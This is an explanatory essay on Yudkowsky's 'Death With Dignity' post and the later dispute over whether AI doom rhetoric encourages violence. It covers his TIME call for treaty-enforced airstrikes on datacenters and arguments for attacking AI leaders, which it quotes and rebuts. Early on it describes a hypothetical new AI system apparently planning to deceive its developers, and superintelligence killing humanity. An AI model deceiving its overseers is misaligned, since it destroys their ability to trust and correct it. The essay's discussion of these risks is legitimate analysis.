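# Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" warning against desperate acts, and the dispute over doom rhetoric and violence

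## What the 2022 post said about desperate and deceptive acts

In a LessWrong post on 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the phrase "death with dignity" for the attitude he recommended to people who expect advanced artificial intelligence to kill everyone. He meant that they should keep working on the problem despite terrible odds, without lying about the odds or doing something dreadful because of them. Yudkowsky is a writer and researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on making very capable AI systems safe. LessWrong is a discussion site used by many people who share his concern. The post has since become a reference point in a wider dispute over whether predictions of human extinction encourage violence. That dispute intensified after Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME magazine, and again after an attack in April 2026 on the home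 of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

The technical problem behind the post is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky thinks that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task, would wipe humanity out if it had the wrong goals. He opened the post by declaring that humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". He imagined researchers who study the inner workings of AI models telling the managers of a leading laboratory that a new system may be planning to deceive them. The managers ask what they can do, and nobody knows. The project goes ahead because rivals are close behind and the evidence is uncertain. If two of the leading companies did stop, Yudkowsky wrote, a third would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He put the chance of survival at roughly 0%. His view has barely changed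 since, according to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book he later wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares.

### Dignity, measured in bits

Few people can work hard to double their chance of survival if that only raises it, in Yudkowsky's deliberately absurd phrase, "from 0% to 0%". He proposed changing the goal instead. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds*, a short summary on a LessWrong mirror site, compares this with changing one's beliefs, which most people call hope. A false belief distorts a person's other beliefs and worsens their decisions. A new goal can mislead too, but on this reading Yudkowsky thinks it does less damage.

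Under the new goal, an action's dignity is the amount it adds to humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of failure, and the log odds are their logarithm. In base 2, doubling the odds adds one bit of dignity.

A project that raises the chance of survival from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 earns about one bit, because the odds almost exactly double, from 1:9,999 to 1:4,999. A project that raises the chance from 50% to 67% also earns about one bit, because the odds go from 1:1 to about 2:1. The first project adds 0.01 percentage points to the probability of survival, and the second adds about 17 percentage points. Bits add up, so a little over thirteen of them would raise a chance of 1 in 10,000 to an even chance. Yudkowsky agreed that if enough people contributed enough bits, nobody would die after all, but he told his readers not to set their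 hearts on it.

One reader showed in the comments that log odds treat gambles differently from ordinary probability. Suppose a coin toss will leave humanity with a survival chance of either 0.1% or 1%. The average is 0.55%, which beats a certain 0.5%. But the coin toss is worse in log odds, because falling from 0.5% to 0.1% loses about 2.3 bits, while rising to 1% gains only one. One defence is that log odds are a guide for short-run choices. A gambler who expects many more bets stakes a fraction of the bankroll each time, and turns down a 51% chance of doubling everything against a 49% chance of ruin. Similarly, a person who counts dignity, which the post measures in log odds, has a reason to refuse some all-or-nothing plans that a person who counts probability would accept.

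### Fighting on, clever schemes and panic

Most of the rest of the post consists of Yudkowsky's answers to questions from an imagined reader. In Q1 the reader asks whether dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight. "Don't be ridiculous," Yudkowsky replied, because giving up would not improve the log odds of survival. He did admit to trying a little less hard than he had when the chance of survival looked closer to 50% and effort could change it more. But the phrase "dying with dignity" can suggest the surrender he was rejecting. In his reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish noted that a web search for the phrase first brings up terminally ill patients ending their own lives, and that it normally means accepting death.

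The first kind of desperation appears in Q2. A reader has a clever scheme and wants to act as if it will succeed, despite strong arguments that it cannot work. If those arguments are right, the reader reasons, everyone is dead anyway. In terms of expected utility (the value of each outcome, weighted by its probability), all the value seems to lie in the worlds where the scheme succeeds.

Yudkowsky's answer was that someone who reasons like this has stopped living in the world they believe in. They also tend to do it again, assuming each new piece of bad news is false because otherwise we're doomed. He gave no figures, but as an illustration, if someone adopts five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. This person is planning for a world that has roughly one chance in 3,000 of being the real one. Yudkowsky wrote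 that if there were an expected-utility argument for betting everything on an improbable assumption, a person would get to make exactly one such bet, ever.

Yudkowsky expected that if humanity survived, it would be through something nobody had picked in advance. Some part of his gloomy model would turn out wrong in humanity's favour, and people who had kept their resources and judgment could take advantage of it. He hedged even this, since surprises in untested engineering mostly make things worse. A rocket designer who has misunderstood something basic is far more likely to get an early explosion than a cheaper flight. His harsh rule of thumb was that a scheme that looks 40% likely to work in a complicated, untested field has a 0% chance in real life. He thought such schemes usually do active harm as well. They drain resources from sounder work, and their inventors can brush off objections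 by saying "we're all doomed anyways".

In Q3, Yudkowsky advised readers against running through the streets wailing of doom. He told them to have the breakdown in their bedroom or with a trusted friend instead. He argued that public hysteria would teach onlookers to associate belief in doom with people who "act like idiots and can't control their emotions", which would hurt if an unexpected hope appeared later.

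### Lying, bank robbery and the price of failure

Yudkowsky discusses lying at the greatest length. In Q4, the reader asks about pretending that everything is fine so that people can go out with a smile. Yudkowsky first answers from personal inclination, saying that if everyone is going to die, he may as well speak plainly before then. The reader then argues more coldly that calm, ignorant people would not get in the way, and that a faction that exaggerated the hope could raise a lot of money from its supporters. Yudkowsky replies that the reader should never try to reason with expected utilities again.

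The argument behind the insult concerns consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong according to their results. If you suggest to some people that they rob a bank and give the money to the poor, they immediately think of insurance costs, the chance of getting caught, the damage to their reputation, and what would happen if everybody robbed banks for causes they thought good. Philosophers and economists often call indirect results like these, including lost trust and imitation, second-order consequences. People who think of them unprompted see them simply as consequences, and reject the robbery because of them.

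When other people think about robbing banks to help the poor, they count only the gratitude of the poor as a "consequence". They know about the other effects but treat them as an objection to consequentialism, and conclude that consequentialism tells them to rob banks. Yudkowsky advised them to give up consequentialism and ask themselves informally what good behaviour looks like. Otherwise they would end up like a film villain explaining a grand scheme that the audience can see won't work.

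The reader protests that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, already know not to rob banks. Yudkowsky replies that the reader has just proposed a bank robbery with the details changed. He argues that if good people lie, their words stop carrying information and they can no longer coordinate with outsiders or each other. If a real hope then appeared, they would need the public's help, but the public would have no reason to believe them.

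Yudkowsky next discussed deontology, which usually means the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they might do. He used the word for a person's own ethical rules. He allowed that there might be something to argue about if breaking those rules would actually save the world, but he objected to breaking them and losing anyway. "Even if you have a price, should you be that cheap?" he asked. He wrote that his own ethics "aren't for sale at the price point of failure".

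Yudkowsky said that he would take an extreme, unethical step only if it "would really actually save the world", and that no such step exists. Much of his restraint therefore depends on a factual claim about what works, and critics later asked what would remain of it if that claim were wrong. He also added a safeguard against his own judgment. He said he knew that people near the end can become desperate and accept a harebrained plan that has slipped past their filters, and that he would choose to die with dignity instead.

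In the comments, a reader asked about last-ditch "Hail Mary" strategies. Yudkowsky said he was more cheerful about the kind that do no great damage when they fail, and worried about the kind that could "take out the timelines that still had hope in them". The discussion then moved to a plan that involved doing something bad and would probably leave everyone dead even if it succeeded. Yudkowsky told the reader to step back and not damage the reputations of people who were still gathering resources and watching for an opening.

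### "Relatively" safe

In Q5, the imagined reader questions the word "relatively" in Yudkowsky's description of himself as "relatively" safe to be around while the world was ending. Yudkowsky conceded that somebody who had no idea what was coming and would cheerfully party until the end would be safer still. He was comparing himself only with people who believe the world is ending and think it their job to do something about it.

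The reader then said that some of Yudkowsky's self-proclaimed fans did not seem safe at all, and he did not dispute it. "I failed to teach them whatever it is I know," he wrote, adding that with hindsight he would have warned them not to try. He attributed his own caution partly to the libertarian-leaning science fiction he grew up on, in which people who abandon their ethics at the first sign of trouble are the villains. It troubled him that others did not come up with the same reasoning on their own.

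The passage also includes a disclaimer, which sympathetic accounts of the post can easily miss. "Please don't take this as a promise from me to play nice," Yudkowsky wrote, on the grounds that the world is ending and that people define niceness differently. He offered only a prediction, that he mostly expected to play nice because he foresaw no options that would make anything else worthwhile.

The last part of Q5 matters most for the later argument about rhetoric. The reader asked whether it was unwise to speak so plainly "when fools may be driven to desperation". Yudkowsky replied that he had tried for some time to avoid panicking people, and that it had not helped. He now thought humanity would come closer to surviving if people could discuss the danger openly, even though some who overheard might "do unhelpful things". He accepted that risk without estimating how large it was.

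### How much of it was a joke

In Q6, the questioner asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky answers, then immediately calls it a preview of what he might need to say later, if matters became that desperate. The relieved questioner asks which of the two worlds to believe in, and Yudkowsky replies that the only way to decide is to find out what is true. He suggests that people who would rather go by the many serious voices putting advanced AI thirty years away may do so, and will probably be happier and less disruptive for it.

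This annoyed some of the actual readers. One said that if Yudkowsky really thought things were this desperate, the answer to Q6 was exactly the kind of lie that Q4 condemns. Another did not feel deceived, because Yudkowsky had been open about leaving people unable to tell what he believed. A MIRI colleague then posted a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Soares had read and endorsed. As far as the colleague knew, the only joking parts were the post's title, which announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, and the answer to Q6. The rest stated Yudkowsky's views honestly, with colloquial touches such as "0%". MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to share the outlook. Only five of them had replied to the colleague's survey a year earlier, and they put the chance of a disastrous outcome from AI at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98%.

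Loose summaries blur these distinctions. Kraus mentions the April Fool's framing but still describes the post as announcing the nonprofit's new strategy, the part that its author and his colleagues called a joke. The 60-second summary reduces the ethical passages to a warning not to do "anything stupid and rash" and advice to distrust any plan that is far outside normal behaviour and looks bad to many people. Yudkowsky's text has no such general rule, although his advice to people who are bad at consequentialism comes close. The summary prints the warning just above a pointer to remarks by Connor Leahy, head of the alignment company Conjecture, and does not make clear whose words the warning uses. In an interview about the post, Leahy said more bluntly that anyone who concludes that blowing up TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, is a good idea has failed the test: "you are not smart enough to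 do this."

Yudkowsky's examples in the 2022 post were lying and robbing a bank, while the example of sabotage came from Leahy. The post covers physical attacks on people or companies only as part of the general category of extreme and unethical acts. Yudkowsky explicitly applied the post's reasoning to unlawful violence in a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026).

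## Whether near-certain doom would justify extreme acts

Critics of AI doom often say that anyone who truly believed in it would be ready to do terrible things. If a superintelligence is almost certain to kill the roughly eight billion people alive today, an act that raises the chance of survival by one in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives on average, before counting any future generations. Few crimes do harm on that scale. Prison and disgrace are also weaker deterrents for someone who thinks nobody will be alive in ten years. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the general problem that a tiny chance of an enormous gain can push a person who maximises expected value towards almost anything.

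*Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, collected versions of this argument from social media after the attack on Altman's home. Mowshowitz writes a newsletter about AI and also thinks AI is likely to kill everyone. One of the people he quotes, João Camargo, wrote that if AI leaders were likely to cause extinction, killing them would be "clearly justified", and concluded that nobody really believes they are. Another, phrygian, told Yudkowsky that his only logical reason for avoiding small acts of violence was that they are less effective than large ones. On this view, people who believe AI is likely to cause extinction are cowards or frauds if they condemn violence and dangerous if they don't.

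The belief in near-certain doom could be dangerous and still be true. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky mocked the idea that the laws of physics prevent a proposition from being true if somebody might use it to argue for violence. But a commenter on that essay made a case for extreme acts that doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. People who have no other recourse defend themselves, the commenter wrote, and we should not even hope that sane people will refrain from acting against those who "seem to be trying to kill everyone". Most people accept self-defence in ordinary life, but on most accounts it excuses force only when the force is necessary and has some prospect of stopping the threat. Yudkowsky's main reply is that violence against AI developers has no such prospect.

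### A gain of one in 100,000

A reader had already made the expected-value argument in the comments on the 2022 post. The reader, almost certainly the LessWrong user rank-biserial, wrote that the post assumes no unethical strategy will work, but that people should break their ethical rules for a strategy that offers, "say, +1e-5 odds of success". This attribution is based on the page *All of rank-biserial's Comments + Replies*, which includes the answers to this proposal and identifies most of the people in the exchange.

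The user Shmi answered that, according to the post, most people cannot evaluate such odds, and that thinking you have found a loophole is a sign that you are one of them. Another reply went further, saying that most people's judgments about gains of this size "even systematically have the wrong sign", meaning that they think they are helping when they are doing harm. That reply refers to Yudkowsky in the third person, so he probably didn't write it.

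rank-biserial had suggested halting semiconductor supply chains and shunning people who research AI capabilities, to buy time. Yudkowsky asked whether the world would then be saved, and what the chances were that it would survive after buying "three or six more years that way". rank-biserial replied that the odds were low, and admitted to being "not well calibrated on sub 1% probabilities". The admission is awkward because rank-biserial was prepared to act on a probability a thousand times smaller than 1%.

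The objection about signs is easy to work through. Suppose that a person has the size of the effect right but is unsure of its direction, and that the act does as much harm in the bad case as it does good in the good case. If such judgments are right 40% of the time, the expected change in the chance of survival is

0.4 × 0.00001 − 0.6 × 0.00001 = −0.000002.

The apparent gain of 1e-5 has become a loss of 2e-6. An act that seemed to save an average of 80,000 lives would instead lose an average of 16,000. If the judgments are right 60% of the time, the result is a gain of 2e-6, or 16,000 lives. That is a fifth of the original estimate, but a strict maximiser would still accept a few deaths to get it.

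So the objection works only if people's judgment about extreme acts is worse than a coin toss, or if the harm when they are wrong exceeds the good when they are right. The second condition is not hard to meet. If the bad case does twice as much damage, a person who is right 60% of the time again has an expected loss of 2e-6, and would need to be right more than two-thirds of the time to expect a net gain. The first condition requires bias, because someone who was merely ignorant would still be right about half the time. A person might, for instance, count the hoped-for benefit and overlook the lost trust, as Yudkowsky's would-be bank robbers do.

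Commenters in the 2022 thread disagreed about whether even a third world war would help or hurt humanity's chances of surviving AI. One suggested that it might be a great thing, because each side would wreck the other's data centres and chip factories. Another replied that a war would instead make governments take notice of AI and race each other to build it, "and then we die even faster". Neither had much evidence.

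Another commenter in the thread distrusted this sort of caution. The commenter said that people who call themselves consequentialists can use talk of unintended consequences to keep the rules they are comfortable with, because it is easy to stop looking for further effects once you reach the conclusion you want. The complaint is fair, since appealing to unknown side effects cannot settle the matter without some reason to think they are mostly bad.

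### If hope returned

In 2022, Yudkowsky refused to give up his ethics for acts that would fail anyway, which leaves open what he would do if such an act could succeed. If the outlook improved and some drastic act had a real chance of changing the outcome, the post's argument would seem to weaken just when people had most reason to hope.

The argument is weakened less than it first appears, because a person with more hope also has more to lose. A blunder that halves the odds of survival lowers the chance by about 0.005 percentage points if it was 1 in 10,000, but by almost 17 points if it was 50%. A hopeful person therefore can't dismiss a failed gamble as hardly mattering, the way a desperate person can. Still, this is a reason to be careful, and it would not rule out an act that somebody had good reason to think would succeed.

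*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published in April 2026, gives a reason against extreme acts that does not depend on the odds of doom. Yudkowsky argued that unlawful violence cannot stop AI because companies and researchers are replaceable. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, the company would replace him. If Google's founders closed its AI research, the researchers would move to other firms. If a government ruined one company, its rivals would buy the chips instead, and Nvidia would still sell everything it could make. Yudkowsky wrote that if the researcher about to make the next advance died, someone else would make a different one a few months later.

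He contrasted this with causes in which partial success counts. Activists who stop one coal-fired power station keep some carbon dioxide out of the air. But a superintelligence built in another country would still kill everyone, so a ban has to hold everywhere. Shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the victims or even give them 5% more time, because research does not speed up or slow down in proportion to the number of people doing it.

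Yudkowsky then asked how certain a parent would have to be that their child had terminal cancer before they started killing puppies. He answered that certainty is irrelevant, because "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer". This directly addresses critics who think a high enough probability of doom must eventually justify violence, since the probability of doom doesn't determine whether violence would prevent it.

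A commenter who agreed with the conclusion thought the analogy was flawed, because puppies have no connection with cancer, while the head of a leading AI company does have some influence on AI. The commenter suggested imagining someone who bombs nuclear power plants to end cancer, having mistaken something associated with the disease for the thing that has to be removed. This analogy describes the error better, but using it means conceding that the target may have a small causal role. The argument then depends on how easily others could take over that role. Yudkowsky asserted that they could, and gave plausible examples but no measurements.

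### What a delay would be worth

Even if nobody can stop AI by force, an attack might slow it down. Yudkowsky replied that humanity would end up "100% dead after slightly more time". Given his own premises, he dismisses delay too quickly. He has said that survival would probably come from some development nobody foresaw, and more time makes such a development more likely. Delay would also leave more time to negotiate a treaty. One reader of the 2026 essay made this point about peaceful local campaigns, arguing that if Google's AI laboratory closed, the world might gain months to pass international laws or make progress on alignment.

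So delay can have value, but an attack could also damage the prospects that make it valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack set the whole field back by three months and that each month brings a 0.1% chance of an effective treaty. The delay would add about 0.3 percentage points to the chance of survival. If the treaty otherwise had a 10% chance, the attack would do more harm than good if it cut that chance below 9.7%. Attacking one person or company would probably gain much less than three months, for the reasons Yudkowsky gives, and every politician who supports a treaty would have to answer for the attacker.

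Another reader of the essay objected that terror can work indirectly, by drawing attention to a cause or frightening people into changing their behaviour. If enough people left the field at once, others could not replace them. But governments that regard AI as a priority would intervene. A different commenter pointed out that a violent campaign against the industry would have to defeat the American and Chinese militaries, which is much harder than winning a legislative fight. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore still holds, but it depends on the premise that violence drives away allies as well as on his claim that people are replaceable.

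### Corrupted judgment

When people asked Yudkowsky in 2026 whether terrorism would be worthwhile if it could stop AI, he denied having said it would be and linked to his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. The essay gives a reason for restraint that applies even to schemes that look likely to work.

Yudkowsky argues in the essay that evolution shaped humans to seize power and break rules for their own benefit while sincerely believing they were acting for the good of the tribe. So when someone concludes that the greater good requires something terrible, their feeling that the argument is sound is weak evidence that it is. He applies this to the philosophical puzzle in which killing one innocent person is certain to save five, and replies that a human could never know this with the certainty the puzzle assumes. He grants that a mind without the human tendency to corruption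 might be right to kill the one, but refuses to give himself that permission.

This provides the bias that the argument about signs relies on. On Yudkowsky's account, evolution has distorted the kind of judgment people make when they contemplate an extreme act for a good cause. This also explains why he can judge acts by their results and still recommend fixed rules, since people who reason badly about exceptions get better results if they make none.

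But he has not always condemned the exceptions. *Ethical Injunctions*, another of his 2008 essays, discusses the Norwegian ferry Hydro, which saboteurs sank during the Second World War to keep its cargo of heavy water out of the Nazi atomic programme. Eighteen people died and 29 survived. One of the saboteurs, Knut Haukelid, considered warning a man who had helped them, but kept quiet for fear of endangering the mission. Yudkowsky thought Germany very likely would not have got the bomb anyway. He hoped desperately never to face such a choice, but wrote that "in the end, I can't say a word against it".

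The saboteurs were fighting an occupying power in wartime, and their target was a cargo that Germany could not easily replace. An attack on an AI executive meets neither condition. But the passage strongly suggests that Yudkowsky does not think killing civilians is wrong in all circumstances. His restraint rests on distrust of human judgment and on his view of the facts, and phrygian was right to notice how much it depends on the facts.

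### Wrong even if it worked

Mowshowitz wrote that political violence is immoral and ineffective, and that it "would be immoral even if it were effective". His only exception is force that the state needs to enforce the law.

This position has the great advantage of not depending on a forecast. Someone who accepts only the practical argument may start looking for the one irreplaceable person or the one attack that would work, and a clever or disturbed person may think they have found it. Accepting Mowshowitz's rule removes the reason to search. Other people can also rely on the rule without following a long argument about chip supply or the job market for researchers. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought many people find his reasoning unsettling because they expect to hear simply that terrorism is wrong, and instead hear an intricate argument that it would fail.

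Mowshowitz thinks it unfair to infer that people who stress that violence fails would turn violent if they expected it to work. He argues that they discuss whether violence works because that part isn't obvious, while nearly everybody already agrees that it is immoral. This explains the emphasis in most cases but doesn't justify the rule against violence, which Mowshowitz mostly asserts. The same commenter suggested that people need to be able to trust one another most when the world may be ending, but admitted to not being confident of this.

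An absolute rule is also hard to reconcile with resistance to tyranny. Readers of the 2026 essay cited the American revolutionaries and the English Parliament's war against Charles I, and the Norwegian saboteurs present the same difficulty. Mowshowitz could limit his rule to countries where people can still vote, publish and organise, which would cover the attacks he was writing about. Even then, the rule is less useful against someone who already believes that the end justifies the means, and the practical argument is meant for such people. Some AI safety researchers made a similar point in 2026. They agreed that trying to murder Altman was evil but doubted that calling it evil would persuade anyone who was contemplating it.

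### The record of nonviolent movements

To support the claim that violence drives away allies, Yudkowsky wrote that "statistics show" movements with nonviolent doctrines more often achieve their goals, especially in states with functioning police. He gave no figures, and several readers asked for them.

The best-known figures come from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Both kinds have done worse since, though nonviolent campaigns still succeed more often. In a 2020 article, *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and only 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010.

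These numbers fit Yudkowsky's general claim, but they describe mass campaigns to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. People who want an AI treaty are seeking a policy change, and one man with a petrol bomb is not a mass campaign. The comparison is also observational, and movements may turn to violence where peaceful methods already had little chance. Max Abrahms's *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006) is closer to the relevant case. It examined 28 groups that the United States had designated as terrorist organisations, which had achieved 7% of their 42 policy goals. But these were still organised groups, and most had far greater resources than a lone attacker.

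One reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* had reviewed the research on protests a few months earlier. The reader was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40% confident that violence backfires. Part of the evidence was a 2021 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments by Orazani and colleagues, which found a strong statistical effect that may not carry over to real life. The reader also could not find good direct evidence on the most relevant case, a largely peaceful movement with a few violent people on its fringe.

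Others thought even this was too confident. One objected that researchers have little incentive to publish a paper showing that violent protest works, and that successful movements tend to hide or excuse their past violence. They also pointed to members of the Weathermen, an American militant group of the 1970s, who later obtained university posts. Another reader replied that a former militant's good career does not mean the group achieved its aims. The research gives Yudkowsky moderate support. It suggests that violence is a poor strategy for a political cause, but it can't establish his stronger claim that a violent act must harm the cause.

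### Dignity or "outs"

If much depends on people judging their own schemes correctly, their attitude toward those schemes matters. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish proposed replacing Yudkowsky's slogan with an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. The player works out which cards those are and plays as though one will turn up, even if it probably won't. Ladish thought this described the same strategy as Yudkowsky's in a more motivating way, and reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost some motivation after hearing so often that every plan would fail.

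Yudkowsky told readers not to stake everything on one unlikely scheme, and said that most crazy or violent plans are "really dumb and unlikely to work". Several commenters thought these warnings were too weak to counter his card-game metaphor. A Magic player knows what is in the deck, and so can sensibly sacrifice everything else for the sake of one card, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive. Suppose that a plan you know about has a 1% chance of saving the world and that developments you haven't thought of add another 2%. If you doubled your plan's chance by wrecking the others, you would feel you were playing to win while lowering the total from 3% to 2%.

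One commenter added that plans that do enormous damage are much easier to find than plans that solve the problem, so a few readers who drew the wrong lesson could outweigh many who drew the right one. Ladish accepted the concern but answered that people drawn to rash and destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. The example is not very reassuring, because the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

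"Dignity" is a better guide when the chances are unknown. In a 2021 conversation reproduced in *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity*, Yudkowsky said that people dying with more dignity would be better placed to use a miracle if one occurred. A defender of the slogan replied to Ladish that people can often tell which of two plans is more dignified when they cannot tell which is more likely to prevent extinction.

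The word "dignity" protects against desperate acts mostly through its ordinary meaning. Under Yudkowsky's formal definition, any act that raised the log odds of survival would count as dignified, however horrible. But people can tell immediately whether firebombing a house would be dignified in the ordinary sense, whereas they would have to estimate probabilities to decide whether it might be an "out". Ladish's phrase may well be better at keeping people at work, but it is a worse guard against desperate gambles.

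## The TIME article and the line between state force and private violence

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote for a specialist forum about how individuals should behave. In his TIME article, published on 29 March 2023, he told a mass audience what governments should do. The same day, an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this pause would be better than nothing, but he did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little.

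Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the computing jobs that produce the most powerful models, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used for this work, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient.

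The most disputed sentence concerned countries that stayed outside the agreement. If intelligence reports showed one of them building a GPU cluster, Yudkowsky wrote, other countries should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that diplomats should treat preventing extinction by AI as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

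The article came up at a White House press briefing within two days, according to a later TIME profile of Yudkowsky. One user of the Effective Altruism Forum sent it to four friends outside the field. All four favoured more caution or more safeguards, and two found the tone overwrought. The user didn't report any of them objecting to the airstrikes, though four friends are too small a sample to generalise from.

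### "You're going to get someone killed"

People in the AI industry objected at once. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote on the day of publication that Yudkowsky was "going to get AI researchers murdered at some point". He called the airstrike proposal a direct call for violence. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, answered that everybody who wants the police to arrest criminals favours violence in that sense, but "advocating for laws is not advocating for violence". He said Achiam was spreading the idea they both wanted to suppress. *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, a later post, includes their exchange.

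Mike Solana, founder of the technology publication Pirate Wires, was more worried about Yudkowsky's audience. In *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* (2023), he wrote that there was no shortage of "crazy people in this world" looking for a reason to act, though he did not suspect that Yudkowsky himself would attack anybody. He ended with "You're going to get someone killed."

The article gives this worry some force. Yudkowsky told readers that work in certain buildings would lead to the deaths of their children, and that destroying such a building could be worth the risk of nuclear war. He also wrote that it would feel like a miracle if governments adopted his policy, and two days later he said outright that he did not expect them to. A reader who believed all of this would have reason to want the buildings destroyed and little hope that anyone with legal authority would do it.

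But Solana undercut his own warning. He compared AI doomers to people who call abortion murder, and said that of those people, he had only ever believed the ones who planted pipe bombs. He was treating violence as the test of sincerity, as Yudkowsky's critics would again in 2026.

### The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

The Forum discussion began with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (jacquesthibs, 2023), in which the user posted excerpts from the article and worried that the proposal would fail and damage the credibility of people who work on alignment. Another user, David Mathers, thought that a prominent figure's call for pre-emptive strikes, even on nuclear powers, made it urgent to reject "naive utilitarianism", by which he meant doing something drastic on the basis of a quick calculation of expected value.

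Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, agreed with the warning but defended the policy. He wrote that the possible need for treaties "with teeth" did not mean "open season on terrible naively consequentialist ideas", and referred readers to the question-and-answer section of the 2022 post. This was sensible advice for individuals, but it did less to answer Mathers's worry about what governments might do, since they can miscalculate in the same way.

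Mathers then objected to the word "treaty", arguing that Yudkowsky wanted to strike countries whether or not they had signed, and that this "is not a treaty enforcement mechanism." Daniel Eth, another participant, replied that a country that refused to join the Biological Weapons Convention and then openly flouted it might also face military action. Eth expected diplomacy and economic sanctions to come first, and thought smaller countries would probably give in before anybody used force.

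In a clarification on 31 March, Yudkowsky accepted that most treaties bind only their signatories and agreed that a threat to strike an outsider would be "extraordinary". He offered Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. The strike shows that a country can destroy a dangerous facility abroad without starting a general war, but it's an awkward example of lawful force because the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it as a violation of the UN Charter. A Forum user added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria. Another pointed out that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons.

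### Lawful and unlawful force

Yudkowsky's fullest reply came three years later, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. It begins by agreeing with libertarians that law rests on force, since someone who refuses to pay taxes and keeps resisting arrest may get shot. He had said much the same on 30 March 2023, writing that an effective treaty might mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people outright. He argued that being frank about this harm would help honest opponents make the case that it was too great.

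In 2026 he put more weight on how the two kinds of force differ for the people who live with them. In a well-run state, official force is predictable and avoidable, and it comes from a few known sources whose rules ordinary people can learn. People can avoid being shot by paying their taxes, and even a peasant who unjustly has to hand over two-thirds of the harvest knows how to stay safe. Nobody can list every potential random attacker in advance or learn rules for staying safe from them. Yudkowsky wanted Altman to face only official force, and to be able to avoid it by not building a superintelligence.

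Yudkowsky's distinction between state force and private violence requires force to be predictable and to come from a few authorised sources. Predictability alone isn't enough, because a protection racket is predictable and avoidable for shopkeepers who pay, and a terrorist group could announce that it would attack anyone who trained a model above a certain size. If every group with a cause could enforce its own rules, nobody could keep track of them. One commenter on the essay objected that states can be capricious too, especially when officials get used to making exceptions to their own laws, but Yudkowsky had limited his claim to states that work well. In 2023 he had also allowed that some lawful force is wrong and that one can make a case for John Brown, the American abolitionist who took up arms against slavery.

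A participant in the 2023 Forum discussion gave a possibly better reason to distinguish state force from private violence. People who think doom far more likely than most experts do should be wary of taking extreme action based on that belief, even if they have tried to allow for the disagreement. Recommending the action to governments is less dangerous because governments also hear from experts with more typical views, a check that is missing when an attacker acts alone.

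### A ban that other countries would enforce

The distinction is harder to apply between countries, because no world government has authority over all of them. In Yudkowsky's short version of the treaty, governments would gather the expensive chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* presents an agreement that MIRI researchers have since drafted. Their draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The researchers think the agreement would work technically if countries adopted it now, but they think the political will does not yet exist.

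Some opponents say that only a worldwide tyranny could enforce such a ban. Yudkowsky replies that countries have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without making everybody on Earth obey the International Atomic Energy Agency every day. He adds that very few people want to spend billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal data centre. This argument is persuasive as long as training a dangerous model costs billions of dollars. But his 2023 plan was to keep lowering the cap on computing power as algorithms improved, so inspectors would eventually have to monitor smaller and cheaper machines.

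He gives several reasons for mentioning airstrikes openly. Some treaties exist only on paper, and he wanted this one to be real. If he had left out enforcement, critics would have said he had not thought about it. He also argues that wars often begin because a government misjudges what others will fight over. On one account, Hitler read Britain's politely worded warnings about Poland as conciliatory, and Saddam Hussein may have made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait in 1990.

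Yudkowsky considers a test case in which North Korea, which he believes has around 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He would have diplomats say that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond to a strike with nuclear weapons, because its leaders probably know how badly that would end for them, but he would support the strike despite that risk.

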